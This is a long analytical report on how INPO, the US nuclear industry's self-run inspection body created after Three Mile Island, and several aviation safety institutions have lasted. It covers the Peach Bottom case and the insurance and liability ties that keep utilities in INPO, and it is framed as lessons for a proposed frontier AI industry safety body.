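# Nuclear and aviation safety bodies that outlasted the accidents behind them, and what they suggest for AI

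## The accidents, the safety bodies they produced, and the contrast with pandemics

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the American nuclear power industry's inspection and training body. Electric utilities set it up in 1979, within a year of the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and they still fund it, govern it and submit to its inspections. Commercial aviation also has safety institutions that date from particular crashes and have lasted for decades. By contrast, governments have raised spending on pandemic preparedness after outbreaks and then let it fall. Both histories are now relevant to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. According to press reports of September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning an industry-run safety body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

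### Three Mile Island

At 4:00 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a pump stopped at Three Mile Island and the plant's second reactor shut itself down, as designed. A relief valve opened to let off pressure but failed to close, so cooling water kept draining out of the reactor. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the water, but the operators did not realise that the valve was stuck, and they cut the emergency flow back. Without enough water, the core overheated and part of it melted. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and no instrument showed directly that the cooling water was turning to steam. The commission concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

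*Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004), a history sponsored by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calls the accident the worst in American commercial nuclear power. The physical harm to the public was very small because most of the radiation stayed inside the plant. One projection cited by the commission that investigated the accident put the extra cancer deaths among some two million people within 50 miles at 0.7, compared with about 325,000 expected anyway. The main harm to people nearby was severe but short-lived mental stress. For several days officials discussed a mass evacuation, partly because some NRC staff wrongly feared a hydrogen explosion inside the reactor vessel. The investigating commission estimated the direct financial cost at $1 billion to $2 billion, most of it for replacement power.

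President Carter had appointed the twelve-member commission two weeks after the accident. It is usually known as the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. Other investigators had blamed operator error. Kemeny's group agreed that the operators' actions had made the accident serious, but traced the causes of those actions to the organisations around the operators. Training had prepared operators for normal running and hardly at all for serious accidents. The examination standard was also low. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry*, a study of the regulator's reforms, gives the pass mark as 70 percent, with no extra training for those who barely passed. The written procedures were confusing enough to lead operators to take the wrong action.

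The most telling finding was that a warning written 13 months before Three Mile Island had not led to new instructions for operators. In an earlier and very similar event at another plant, operators had also turned off the emergency cooling by mistake, and luck had prevented serious damage. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor system, then urged in writing that operators receive clear new instructions.

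The commission was as hard on the NRC as on the plant's owner. It found that both the regulator and the industry had come to mistake compliance with a mass of complicated rules for safety, and it recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. It also told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, because meeting government rules would not guarantee safe operation.

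### Who moved first

Accounts disagree on whether the utilities created INPO on the commission's advice. According to *Our History*, from the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO, INPO's international counterpart), INPO formally opened in December 1979 in response to the commission's recommendations. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, the utilities incorporated INPO before the commission published its recommendations.

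Documents from 1979 and early 1980 show that the nuclear industry proposed an operations institute before the Kemeny report came out. In April 1979 the utilities formed a committee of eight senior executives to direct their response to the accident, and a second industry committee soon recommended the institute, according to *The Electric Industry's Response to Current Events*, a talk that Selby, the head of a Michigan utility, gave as the report was coming out. William Lee of Duke Power, the chairman of INPO's board, also dated the idea to April and May when he briefed the regulator in March 1980 (NRC, *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1980). Both men had an interest in presenting the industry as the first mover, but an internal NRC memorandum, Mattson's *August 17, 1979 Meeting with Industry Representatives on Establishment of an Institute* (1979),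 also records that four industry groups announced the plan on 28 June.

The commission reported on 30 October and mentioned the "recently created" INPO as a possible vehicle for the self-policing it wanted. On 7 December President Carter called on the industry to set safety standards and monitor compliance with them, and INPO formally opened that month.

The plan came four months before the report, so the report's recommendations cannot have prompted it, though the inquiry itself may well have. Utility executives drew up their plan while a presidential commission was taking evidence and Congress and the NRC were running their own investigations. Selby said that nuclear power was "on trial, probably for its life". The danger was real, since six of the presidential commission's twelve members voted to stop all new construction permits until the regulator adopted stricter rules on where plants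 could stand, one vote short of the majority needed for a formal recommendation. The utilities acted first but under threat, and both facts help explain INPO's later history.

The *Discussion Paper on the Establishment of an Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* sets out plans for INPO to have a staff of 200 and running costs of $11 million a year. Loftness (1979), of the industry's research institute, sent it in draft to the NRC's chairman on 5 September. By March 1980 INPO had the $11 million but only 36 people, 11 of them on loan from utilities.

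### Other shocks, other bodies

A shock, as used here, is an accident or outbreak that suddenly increases attention, funding and political will for safety. Three Mile Island was one, and the table lists it with four others that left an institution behind.

| Shock | Body that followed | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon, June 1956 | Federal Aviation Agency, 1958 (now the Federal Aviation Administration, FAA) | US government |
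| Crash of TWA Flight 514 in Virginia, December 1974 | Aviation Safety Reporting System, 1976 | NASA, with FAA money |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | INPO, December 1979 | US nuclear utilities |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), 1989 | Nuclear operators worldwide |
| Crashes of ValuJet 592 and TWA 800, May and July 1996 | Commercial Aviation Safety Team, 1997–98 | Government and industry jointly |

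A list like this includes only the shocks that had lasting results. It doesn't show how many accidents led to nothing, or to a body that closed after a few years, so it isn't evidence that shocks usually have lasting results.

The bodies also do different jobs. A regulator, such as the NRC or the FAA, is a government agency that writes binding rules, licenses operators and punishes breaches. An industry-run safety body, such as INPO or WANO, inspects the firms that fund and govern it and has no legal power over them. An accident investigator works out why an accident happened and recommends changes but cannot order them. The National Transportation Safety Board does this permanently for American aviation, whereas the Kemeny Commission investigated one accident for six months and disbanded. A reporting system collects accounts of errors and near misses (events that could have become accidents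 but did not) and protects the staff who submit them from punishment or exposure. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team fits none of these descriptions exactly, because regulators and airlines sit on it together and agree on safety measures from shared data.

Most of the lasting aviation institutions are public or joint, so their survival is little evidence of whether an industry can police itself. The nuclear case bears on that question directly. *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011), a set of slides by a former nuclear executive, lists independence among the reasons for INPO's success, but it also describes a board of chief executives and other senior executives. INPO can therefore be independent of any one utility, but it is not independent of utilities as a group.

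Public ownership does not remove conflicts of interest either. Until the mid-1970s a single agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, judge the two duties incompatible and describe how the agency gradually lost credibility on safety by putting promotion and weapons work first. Congress split the agency in 1974, creating the NRC.

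### Drift, panic and neglect, and shared fate

A long run without accidents is itself a danger. Before 1979, American nuclear plants had operated for years with no evidence of injury to the public. The Kemeny Commission found that the belief in their safety had grown into a conviction, so people stopped asking whether the existing safeguards were enough. Safety practice then tends to loosen gradually as the accident-free period continues, a process called drift.

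Drift can happen in the daily work of a fully funded organisation. In the panic-and-neglect cycle, by contrast, spending on a danger jumps after a shock and falls as memory fades, until the next shock raises it again. Pandemic preparedness is the standard example, and its budget records are good enough to trace these rises and falls.

One common explanation for the difference between reactors and pandemics is shared fate, meaning that one firm's accident damages every firm in the industry. Lee told the NRC in March 1980 that utilities across the country now understood that they depended on one another for safety, and the political scientist Joseph Rees later described nuclear operators as "hostages of each other". A utility in Arizona had reason to care about training in Pennsylvania, since another meltdown anywhere could close its own plant. Preparedness budgets have no similar group with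 a stake in protecting them. A legislature that runs down a stockpile of medical supplies faces no consequences until the next outbreak, by which time many of its members will have left office. The explanation is plausible, but nuclear operators differ from health ministries in many other ways, including having a strong regulator, so shared fate may explain less of the difference than it seems to.

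### Four tests of lasting vigilance

It is easy to take the survival of an institution for the survival of the care that created it. Lasting vigilance, as the term is used here, requires a body to pass four separate tests:

1. It still exists.
2. It keeps its money and staff.
3. It keeps its demands on members.
4. It still finds problems and gets them corrected.

INPO's dealings with Commonwealth Edison, which then ran the largest nuclear programme in the United States, show that a safety body can pass some of the tests and fail others. In 1997, when INPO was eighteen years old, its evaluators told the company that its nuclear programme "has never run well" and would not do so without a major change of management culture, as Nuclear Engineering International reported when the findings became public. INPO existed, could afford to send inspection teams, used blunt language and had found the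 problem, so it passed the first three tests and the first half of the fourth, but it had failed to get the problem corrected. By its evaluators' own account, the programme had not run well at any time since INPO was founded, and two of the company's stations, Zion and LaSalle, were idle when the news came out. One utility does not show how INPO did across the country, though Commonwealth Edison was too large to dismiss as an oddity.

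The third test now faces a complication, because a body can hold its existing members to the same standard as ever while a growing part of the industry stays outside. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, but several start-ups planning new kinds of reactor have been reluctant to join, according to E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. In July 2026, TerraPower became the first advanced-reactor company to join (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026).

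### What the evidence can show

No single kind of evidence covers all four tests. Interviews with plant staff, and the histories that draw on them, are the best guide to how inspection works from the inside and why managers tolerate it, but the people most willing to talk are often those who believe in the system. Statutes, insurance terms and court rulings show what a company stands to lose if it leaves or ignores the inspectors, which bears on the third test, but a company may have much to lose by leaving a body whose inspections are poor.

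Accident and reliability statistics can show whether plants and aircraft became safer, but it is much harder to tell what caused the improvement. After 1979, the NRC's rules, operator training and control-room design all changed at about the same time as INPO was founded, and no comparable group of American reactors operated without INPO.

The fourth test depends most on inquiries and audits into later failures. These sources overrepresent what went wrong, because investigators seldom write up faults that inspectors caught in time. Comparisons with similar bodies in other industries and countries help separate what is general from what is specific to reactors, but the industries differ so much that a comparison rarely isolates one cause. Budget records are the most direct evidence on the second test. They show whether funding continued each year, but not whether it was spent well.

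## How the nuclear industry inspects itself: interviews and histories

INPO's central activity is the plant evaluation, in which a visiting team spends about two weeks watching a nuclear plant at work and compares what it sees with standards the industry has written for itself. The team includes experienced staff from other operators, so this is a form of peer evaluation. INPO describes these evaluations in its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), written for a treaty under which countries report on the safety of their reactors. It wrote a newer version in January 2025 for the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which came out in May 2026.

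In that newer version INPO counted 22 members, down from 27 in 2007. No operator had left, so the decline means that fewer companies hold licences. For 2007 INPO reported about 360 staff and a budget of $81.6 million, mostly from members' dues. Those figures are too old to describe INPO today, but they give a fair measure of its growth over its first three decades. The founders had planned for 200 staff and $11 million a year, so by 2007 INPO had nearly twice the planned staff and, even after inflation, more than twice the planned budget.

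### A two-week visit

In 2007 an INPO evaluation team had about 15 to 20 members. It included INPO's own staff, senior reactor operators and specialists on loan from other utilities, a few employees of the host company, and an executive from elsewhere in the industry as adviser. Utilities lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments in 2006, when American plants had 33 evaluations. They also lent staff for 18 to 24 months at a time, and these longer loans supplied about a third of INPO's technical staff. Borrowed evaluators bring recent experience and go home with ideas from other plants.

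Each plant could expect an evaluation team about every two years. Roughly every six years, the team came from WANO and included evaluators from abroad.

The evaluators work from INPO's written performance objectives and criteria. Utilities help draft these, but INPO makes the final decisions, according to Wallace. The criteria deliberately go beyond the law. An NRC inspector checks whether a plant complies with particular federal rules, while an INPO evaluator judges how far it falls short of the industry's best practice. The team covers operations, maintenance, engineering, radiation protection, chemistry and training, as well as matters that involve several departments, such as safety culture. It watches control-room crews handle simulated emergencies and, if the timing allows, observes a refuelling shutdown or a start-up.

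Most of the observations that evaluators work from are minor. Some field notes from a December 1985 evaluation of Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two working reactors, are in a file that Austin (1988), then president of the plant's owner, sent to the NRC. An evaluator watching a change of shift saw an operator hand over his rounds to a colleague who had fire-detector duty that day and would not be making the rounds. Another operator, who had just taken over, did not know whether a cooling pump had run the previous evening. The team used a batch of such notes to write a finding, in this case that operators needed to follow the handover procedure more closely. It then attached a recommendation and checked whether earlier teams had found the same thing.

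The visit ends with an exit meeting with the utility's chief executive. The team presents the plant's strengths and "areas for improvement", and can add remarks that are too subjective for the written report. In January 1985, for example, INPO told Philadelphia Electric, Peach Bottom's owner, that the plant's managers expected headquarters to overrule them if they enforced high standards. Such a remark would be hard to prove, but it may be more useful to a chief executive than a list of faulty labels.

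The chief executive also learns the plant's rating. INPO introduced an overall assessment after its 1983 workshop for chief executives and later turned it into a number. In 2007 the scale ran from 1 (excellent) to 5 (margin of safety substantially reduced), and INPO had not given a 5 for more than a decade. By 2021 the scale apparently stopped at 4, according to a notice to union members about a visit by 20 evaluators to the Nine Mile Point plant in New York (Bradshaw, 2021). The plant held a 2 at the time.

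A plant's ratings over time are weak evidence of whether it is safer than it was twenty years ago. According to INPO, the number of plants in the top two categories stayed about constant while its standards rose. If so, a rating of 2 was harder to earn in 2007 than in 1987. Outsiders cannot check this because they see neither the ratings nor the evaluations behind them.

After the visit, the utility commits to specific corrections in a written reply, which INPO includes in the final report. The next team checks whether the corrections worked. Plants with poor ratings get an extra "progress check" in between. INPO also evaluates the headquarters of companies with several plants every four to six years, and it makes shorter visits on single technical problems. For instance, it began visits on main generators in 2004, after serious generator failures had doubled between 1999 and 2003.

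The routine has changed since 2007. The Utilities Service Alliance (2019), a cooperative of nuclear operators, reported that INPO tested a revised evaluation process at the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota. INPO now monitors plants' operating data continuously between visits. This should help it notice a decline sooner, but the data are less likely to show how people behave in the control room at night.

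### Training, events and help for weak plants

INPO runs three other programmes alongside the evaluations. The first addresses the Kemeny Commission's complaint about training. Every American nuclear plant must earn accreditation for the courses that prepare its staff for twelve kinds of job, from shift manager to chemistry technician, and must renew it every four years. INPO helps the plant prepare and sends a team to review the courses, but a separate National Nuclear Accrediting Board decides whether to accredit them. The board sits in panels of five, with at most two members from utilities, and draws some of the others from NRC nominations. It can put a programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation. These decisions are more separate from INPO than its plant ratings, which its own managers decide. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told E&E News that the NRC has in effect delegated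 some of its authority over operations and maintenance training to INPO.

INPO also collects reports of equipment failures and operating events from every plant, looks for patterns and sends out warnings with recommended actions. Its evaluators then check whether each plant has taken those actions. This programme addresses the failure to pass on the warning written before Three Mile Island.

An episode at Peach Bottom shows how a warning could still fail to reach operators. In December 1983 INPO wrote to utilities about several recent events in which operators had mishandled control rods, the devices that regulate the nuclear reaction, and asked them to discuss the events with every shift. A formal report followed in 1984. In March 1986 operators at Peach Bottom made a similar error. INPO sent a specialist, who found that the training coordinator had put the 1984 report on the operators'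 monthly reading list and that the operations engineer had taken it off.

Accounts differ on how much training mattered. All four operators had passed tests on control rods within the previous seven months, and the specialist concluded that a lack of training did not seem to have been a major factor. Two years later, INPO's president, Zack Pate, still included the lack of training on earlier events in his list of the plant's failings.

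The last programme is assistance. A plant can ask for help with a particular problem, or INPO can suggest it, and weaker plants have priority. INPO sends its own staff and someone from another plant who does the task especially well, and the plant being helped receives a written report. Competing companies also help one another informally. When the River Bend plant in Louisiana had trouble controlling its reactor in 2006, one of its operators called an Exelon manager he had met on an industry committee. According to Reliabilityweb, the manager spent a week there with his employer's approval, although Exelon competed with River Bend's owner.

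### Pressure without legal force

INPO cannot fine a utility or order a reactor to shut down. Its influence depends largely on the attention of chief executives. Each year it brings them and their senior nuclear managers together for a conference, which has full attendance, according to Wallace. Part of the conference is a closed session. Mary Jo Rogers, who once ran management development at Exelon's nuclear business, writes on Reliabilityweb that INPO shows the chief executives a forced ranking from the best performer to the worst. Someone has to come last, however good the industry has become, and the chief executives control the plants' budgets and senior appointments.

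The ranking appears to conflict with INPO's promises of confidentiality. INPO describes its dealings with each member as private and says members should not share the details of a plant's evaluation. These accounts could both be true if chief executives see competitors' ranks but not the findings behind them. A low rank would still embarrass an executive.

INPO has a written policy for escalating when a member does not respond. Its president speaks first to the member's chief executive and then, if necessary, to the member's board of directors. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership, which would make it hard for the company to get insurance. By 2007 it had never done so. The threat may be very effective, or INPO may be reluctant to carry it out, and the lack of suspensions alone doesn't show which.

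Wallace recalls that some member utilities challenged INPO during its first five years, and that a review by senior executives then gave it more authority. Ellis, a former INPO president, lists INPO's independence from its board, its members and the regulator among its strengths. The early dispute suggests that the members granted this independence and chose to expand it when they could have withdrawn it.

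### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1988

INPO usually escalates in private. Outsiders can follow the Peach Bottom case almost letter by letter, though, because Philadelphia Electric gave the correspondence to the NRC and the papers later became public. The file is mostly INPO's version of events, with a few of the company's replies.

In December 1984 INPO evaluators found that the plant's performance was declining and that many of its problems were old. INPO told the chief executive, James Everett, and the president, John Austin, that it thought managers were unwilling to confront poor work, and it scheduled the next evaluation earlier than usual. In December 1985 the evaluation team recorded 431 deficiencies, and INPO rated the plant 5. Only three of the 44 other plants INPO had evaluated since its previous visit had done as badly.

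The exit meeting in January 1986 went poorly. The company's managers had studied the findings beforehand and successfully disputed four or five of them, and the discussion stayed on those. Six days later, Pate wrote to Everett that the company's staff were using their knowledge to defend the status quo, and that the plant would still compare badly with most others even if a fifth of the observations were wrong. Everett replied that Pate had misread the company's response. He accepted that the plant needed significant improvement and promised not to rest until INPO rated it among the best.

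A small INPO team returned in April and saw some progress. It also saw a shift technical adviser, who gives the crew engineering advice, kick an operator behind the knee at the controls of a running reactor. No supervisor reprimanded the adviser. The NRC was giving similar warnings by then. In a June 1986 review it complained of complacency and sloppy work, and in November its chairman met Everett in private. INPO had evaluated the plant again in October and seen enough improvement to raise its rating to 4.

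On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. INPO had not discovered this. In late 1986 the company had hired six General Electric engineers to make the control-room crews more professional. The engineers told the company's managers what they saw and, when nothing changed, told the NRC.

INPO had therefore identified weak supervision more than two years before the shutdown but missed its most dangerous result, and it had raised the plant's rating less than five months before the NRC acted. The inspection method may be part of the reason. The plant knew when evaluators were coming, and even a badly run crew is likely to stay awake while evaluators are watching.

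After the shutdown Everett asked INPO for help, and it formed a panel of five, four of them managers from other utilities. The company's recovery plan put most of the responsibility on the plant, and the panel and Pate both objected. On 28 August 1987 Pate made the argument to a committee of the company's board of directors. He reasoned that operating crews are much the same everywhere, so when all of a plant's crews behave badly, the cause is the climate that management has created. He also pointed out that the company planned psychological assessments for its operators but not for their managers, and that the operators might well ask why.

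The company's senior executives still disagreed. In September they told the NRC's commissioners that the problems were mainly at the plant, and the chairman, Lando Zech, publicly rebuked them. A spokesman called it the strongest tongue-lashing he had ever heard from Zech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). INPO evaluated the plant again that month and put it back in category 5. At the exit meeting in October, by Pate's account, Everett in effect asked why INPO was bringing him all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

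In December the company refused to let INPO read its internal investigation of the sleeping, and Austin agreed only after a long telephone call from Pate. INPO's reader found seven inches of interview notes but no written analysis. Witnesses described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

Pate made his final appeal in a twelve-page letter of 11 January 1988 to Robert Harrison, who chaired the board committee. He called the crews' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He wrote that the company had removed shift staff and the plant manager, but that nobody at headquarters seemed to have been held accountable. He urged the board to bring in senior people from outside, and asked the company to give copies of the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the chairman of the NRC.

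Austin forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January, commenting that it raised no new substantive issues. He resigned as president five days later, after the letter became public, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group.

This case is weaker evidence than people often assume that an industry-run safety body can bring down a utility's leadership. The timing fits, but the company was under pressure from several directions. The NRC had kept the plant shut for ten months, and the agency's chairman had made clear that he was unhappy with the executives. Consumer representatives and others were asking the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1987) to stop the company charging customers for replacement electricity. The company had also begun looking outside for a new head of its nuclear business before Austin left.

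INPO gave the directors a detailed diagnosis from people they could not dismiss as outsiders, and evidence that senior managers had known about the problems for years. Its private warnings from 1984 to 1986 had failed to change the company. They became more effective once the NRC stopped the plant from earning money, and Pate himself turned to the regulator and the insurer for the last step. Peach Bottom is weaker evidence for an industry-run safety body by itself than for one backed by a government regulator that can impose harsher measures.

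### Rees's explanation

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) offers the best-known explanation of why utilities submit to inspection by their own industry. Rees drew on more than a hundred interviews and called the system communitarian regulation, in which a community of firms controls its members through shared norms and mutual pressure.

The book's title refers to the executives' shared fate, which gave each of them an interest in how the others ran their reactors. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, the commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill later said, similarly, that the utilities created INPO out of self-interest, because an industry's reputation depends on its worst performers.

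Peach Bottom shows a limit to this argument. Shared fate gives strong companies a reason to press a weak one, but Philadelphia Electric shared that fate and still resisted for more than three years. An organisation has to turn the belief in a shared fate into inspections, ratings and awkward meetings. Reactor owners also depended on one another before 1979, but they had not built such an organisation.

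Rees also stressed a professional code of strict procedure, constant training and personal responsibility that came from the US Navy's nuclear submarine programme. INPO's leaders brought it with them. Its first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had commanded the first nuclear submarine, and Pate had spent twenty years in the nuclear navy. Philadelphia Electric also chose a navy veteran, Admiral D. M. Smith, to run Peach Bottom after the shutdown, but the code did not transfer automatically. Within months the employees' association accused him of intimidating staff, and Pate warned that the complaint could cripple his authority.

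The navy connection also makes the model harder to copy. INPO could recruit people who had already learned to run reactors under a demanding common standard, and few other industries have such a pool. Ellis, a retired admiral, later gave a talk at Stanford's CISAC titled *Self-Regulatory Lessons From the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*. The subtitle was a question about why the model cannot be replicated.

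Peer shame is the part of the explanation most closely tied to the closed session. An executive who might argue with a regulator's lawyers has little defence against being ranked low in front of his equals. Yet the Peach Bottom papers show that executives kept defending their record after hearing the worst possible rating in January 1986 and receiving visits and letters from INPO's president. Shame seems to work best on managers who already accept the standard, because those who think the evaluators are mistaken can endure the embarrassment without changing.

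Interviews on this scale are good evidence of how INPO's staff worked and how executives saw their position, including their dependence on one another and their concern about ratings. Rees's larger claim, that this communal pressure transformed nuclear safety, is an inference. The industry safety indicators in his book's appendix cannot separate INPO's effect from that of the other reforms after 1979. The book was also published in 1994, too early to show whether the pressure would last once the executives who remembered Three Mile Island had retired.

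### Who tells the story

Nearly all the people who describe INPO from the inside have worked for it, belonged to it or depended on its goodwill. Wallace was a utility executive, Rogers worked for one of the largest members, and Ellis and Pate ran INPO. Rees was an outsider, but he relied on people who had agreed to talk to him. The regulator also has an interest. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, told E&E News in April 2026 that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and he has cited the industry's safety culture to support a plan to cut the NRC's own inspections. He may be right about INPO's process, since utilities let NRC staff read their INPO reports on site, but members of the public cannot check his claim.

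INPO argues that it must keep its reports secret because plant workers will speak frankly only if they trust that outsiders will not use their words against them, and that it would find fewer problems if the reports were public. This secrecy skews the surviving evidence toward failures. The detailed papers on Peach Bottom and the later criticism of Commonwealth Edison reached the public because something had gone badly wrong.

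Failures are therefore overrepresented in the documents and successes in the testimony. Nobody outside the industry knows how large either distortion is, so we can't assume they cancel out. Peach Bottom is also a single case from INPO's first decade, when its president was forceful and willing to go over a chief executive's head. It shows what INPO could do in 1988, but only INPO's confidential files could show whether it would press a member as hard today.

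## What holds nuclear operators in: law, insurance and court rulings

No law requires a utility to join INPO, but every organisation licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has remained a member continuously, according to INPO's part of the NRC's national report. Rees attributed this loyalty largely to executives' beliefs and feelings. Statutes, regulations and insurance arrangements help test his explanation because they show what a company would lose by leaving.

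A utility that left INPO would probably have trouble with its plant's insurer, and it would lose the easiest way to satisfy the NRC's training rule. Leaving would not cancel or raise the retrospective premium, the best-known legal tie between nuclear operators, because every owner of a large reactor owes it, member or not.

### The bill for a stranger's accident

The retrospective premium is part of the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 to encourage private companies to build reactors. Companies feared ruinous claims after a serious accident, so the act limited what they could owe the public. Today the limit equals the insurance available to the industry, and claimants don't have to prove the operator was at fault.

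The insurance has two layers. Each plant site must carry $500 million of private liability cover, for which the average site paid about $1.5 million in 2025, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident does more than $500 million of damage to the public, the owners of all large reactors (those that can generate at least 100 megawatts of electricity) split the excess equally per reactor. Each share is called a retrospective premium, and owners pay it only after such an accident.

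If an accident caused $2 billion of damage, the private insurance at that site would pay the first $500 million. The other $1.5 billion would be split among the 95 reactors in the scheme, at $15.8 million each. A company with ten reactors would therefore owe $158 million for an accident at another company's plant.

In a much worse accident, the charge reaches its legal maximum, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2026) sets at $158.026 million per reactor. A court can add a surcharge of up to 5 percent if claims look likely to exceed both layers. The table shows the figures for that case.

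| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Maximum premium per reactor, per accident | $158.026 million |
| Premiums from 95 reactors | $15.01 billion |
| With the $500 million of private cover at the accident site | $15.51 billion |
| With the 5 percent surcharge as well | $16.26 billion |
| Bill for an uninvolved owner of ten reactors | $1.58 billion |
| The same bill with the surcharge | $1.66 billion |

The 95 reactors are the 94 in operation and one closed unit at San Onofre in California, whose owner still takes part. The owner of ten reactors would pay over seven years, because the regulation limits payments to $24.714 million per reactor in a calendar year. The company would pay $247 million a year for six years and the remaining $97 million in the seventh. The NRC's national report gives an annual limit of $7.9 million, but this is the size of the surcharge, and the regulation is binding.

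An accident at several reactors could cost more. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) considers an American accident like the 2011 one at Fukushima, Japan, with releases from three reactors on one site, and counts the second layer once for each reactor. On that reading, the owner of ten reactors elsewhere would owe about $5 billion.

Owners cannot easily avoid paying the premium. Each year they must show the NRC that they could raise the money, for instance with a bond, a letter of credit or adequate cash flow. If an owner defaults, the NRC can pay the premium itself, take a claim on the company's property and eventually revoke its operating licence.

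Each reactor carries an equal share, so the scheme does not charge a careless owner more than a careful one. If a company's only reactor had an accident large enough to use up the second layer, that company would owe one share and the blameless owner of ten reactors would owe ten. Large owners therefore have a strong reason to worry about how small ones run their plants. The scheme does much less to deter the company that has the accident, although that company would also lose its reactor and have to buy replacement power.

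Critics quoted by the Congressional Research Service consider the liability limit a subsidy because it shields the industry from the full cost of the worst accidents. Press estimates put damage to the public from Fukushima at more than $90 billion, several times the American limit for one reactor. Supporters answer that victims get an assured source of money, perhaps sooner than through ordinary lawsuits. Congress would decide whether to pay for damage above the limit.

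### Did the premium create INPO?

Some writers credit this mutual liability with creating INPO. Jack Devanney, who writes a blog about nuclear power, argues that Three Mile Island belatedly made utilities realise they were one another's insurers, and they set up INPO in response. Aashish Reddy, also a blogger, makes the milder claim that INPO "emerged partly" because operators saw that someone else's negligence could cost them money.

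The NRC issued its rules on guaranteeing second-layer premiums in January 1977, and the insurers' master policy for that layer, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix I*, runs from 1 August 1977. Utilities had therefore insured one another for about twenty months before the Three Mile Island accident, but they had not set up a body to inspect one another.

The sums were also much smaller. In 1979 the maximum premium was $5 million per reactor, so an owner of ten reactors risked $50 million. Most of the direct cost of Three Mile Island fell outside Price-Anderson. Private insurers had $140 million of liability cover available and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, so the accident did not trigger the retrospective premium, and no other American accident has done so.

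Devanney's account allows for the delay, since he thinks the accident made the utilities take notice. But the accident also led to a presidential inquiry and a real chance that new construction would be halted, which threatened the utilities with losses far greater than $5 million a reactor. The idea of shared danger was not new either. Walker and Wellock write that by the mid-1950s supporters of nuclear power had realised that a single accident could destroy the industry or set it back many years.

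The evidence supports Reddy's "partly" but little more. The premium may have added to the utilities' alarm in 1979, but it had not been enough by itself to make them act. It better explains why INPO has lasted, because the charge has grown so much. The NRC's *Inflation Adjustment to the Price-Anderson Act Financial Protection Regulations* (2008) gives the earlier maximum as $95.8 million, and today's figure is about thirty times that of 1979, unadjusted for inflation. An owner of many reactors now has a large sum at stake in every other owner's membership. Its own membership protects it only indirectly, by keeping the system going.

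### The insurer that reads INPO's reports

Insurance on the plant itself gives a company a more direct reason to stay. After Three Mile Island, the NRC worried that owners might be unable to pay to clean up a damaged reactor. It now requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site to cover stabilising and decontaminating the plant after an accident. The only provider is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the operators it insures.

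INPO members that belong to NEIL have instructed INPO to give the insurer copies of its evaluation reports. NEIL checks them for problems that could affect whether it can insure a plant, and INPO says the results affect members' rates. NEIL can treat a badly run plant differently from a good one, which the retrospective premium doesn't do. NEIL's owners have a reason to do so because they bear the losses.

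If a utility left INPO, NEIL would no longer receive those reports. NEIL might charge more or refuse cover, and the utility would have nowhere else to buy the insurance its licence requires. Devanney thinks it would be "nearly impossible" to insure a plant outside INPO, and INPO has given a similar warning about suspended members.

This reasoning is weakest on whether NEIL would refuse to insure a plant that left INPO. INPO describes an exchange of reports and an effect on rates, but no rule against insuring non-members. E&E News calls INPO's practices a key reference for insurers deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price. NEIL could perhaps send its own inspectors to a plant that had left, at the owner's expense. No utility has tested how NEIL would respond. A chief executive who took a plant out of INPO would be risking its licence to save the dues and the trouble of inspections,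 and the uncertainty may deter companies as effectively as a written rule would.

### Training and the agreements with the NRC

The NRC and INPO periodically revise their memorandum of agreement, and the current version dates from 1 December 2022. INPO gives the NRC some of its general documents and data on plant operations, which the NRC uses in its oversight, so plants don't have to report the same figures twice. NRC staff may watch some INPO field work if the plant agrees, and may attend sessions of the National Nuclear Accrediting Board.

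The NRC relies on INPO most in regulating training. The federal rule *Training and qualification of nuclear power plant personnel* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2025) requires plants to have a systematic training programme for nine categories of worker, revise these programmes to reflect industry experience and keep records for NRC inspectors. The NRC accepts accreditation through INPO as a way of meeting the rule, and in 2023 it reported that every operating plant had accredited programmes.

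A plant outside INPO would still have to satisfy the NRC that it complies with the rule, but without accreditation. The NRC says that recognising accreditation reduces its own evaluation and inspection work, so a plant that left could expect more of both. Accreditation takes a lot of effort to earn. At Palisades, a closed Michigan plant whose owner set out to restart it, more than 50 senior trainers delivered over 178,000 hours of instruction, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades training centre gains INPO accreditation*. Both INPO and the NRC inspected the programme.

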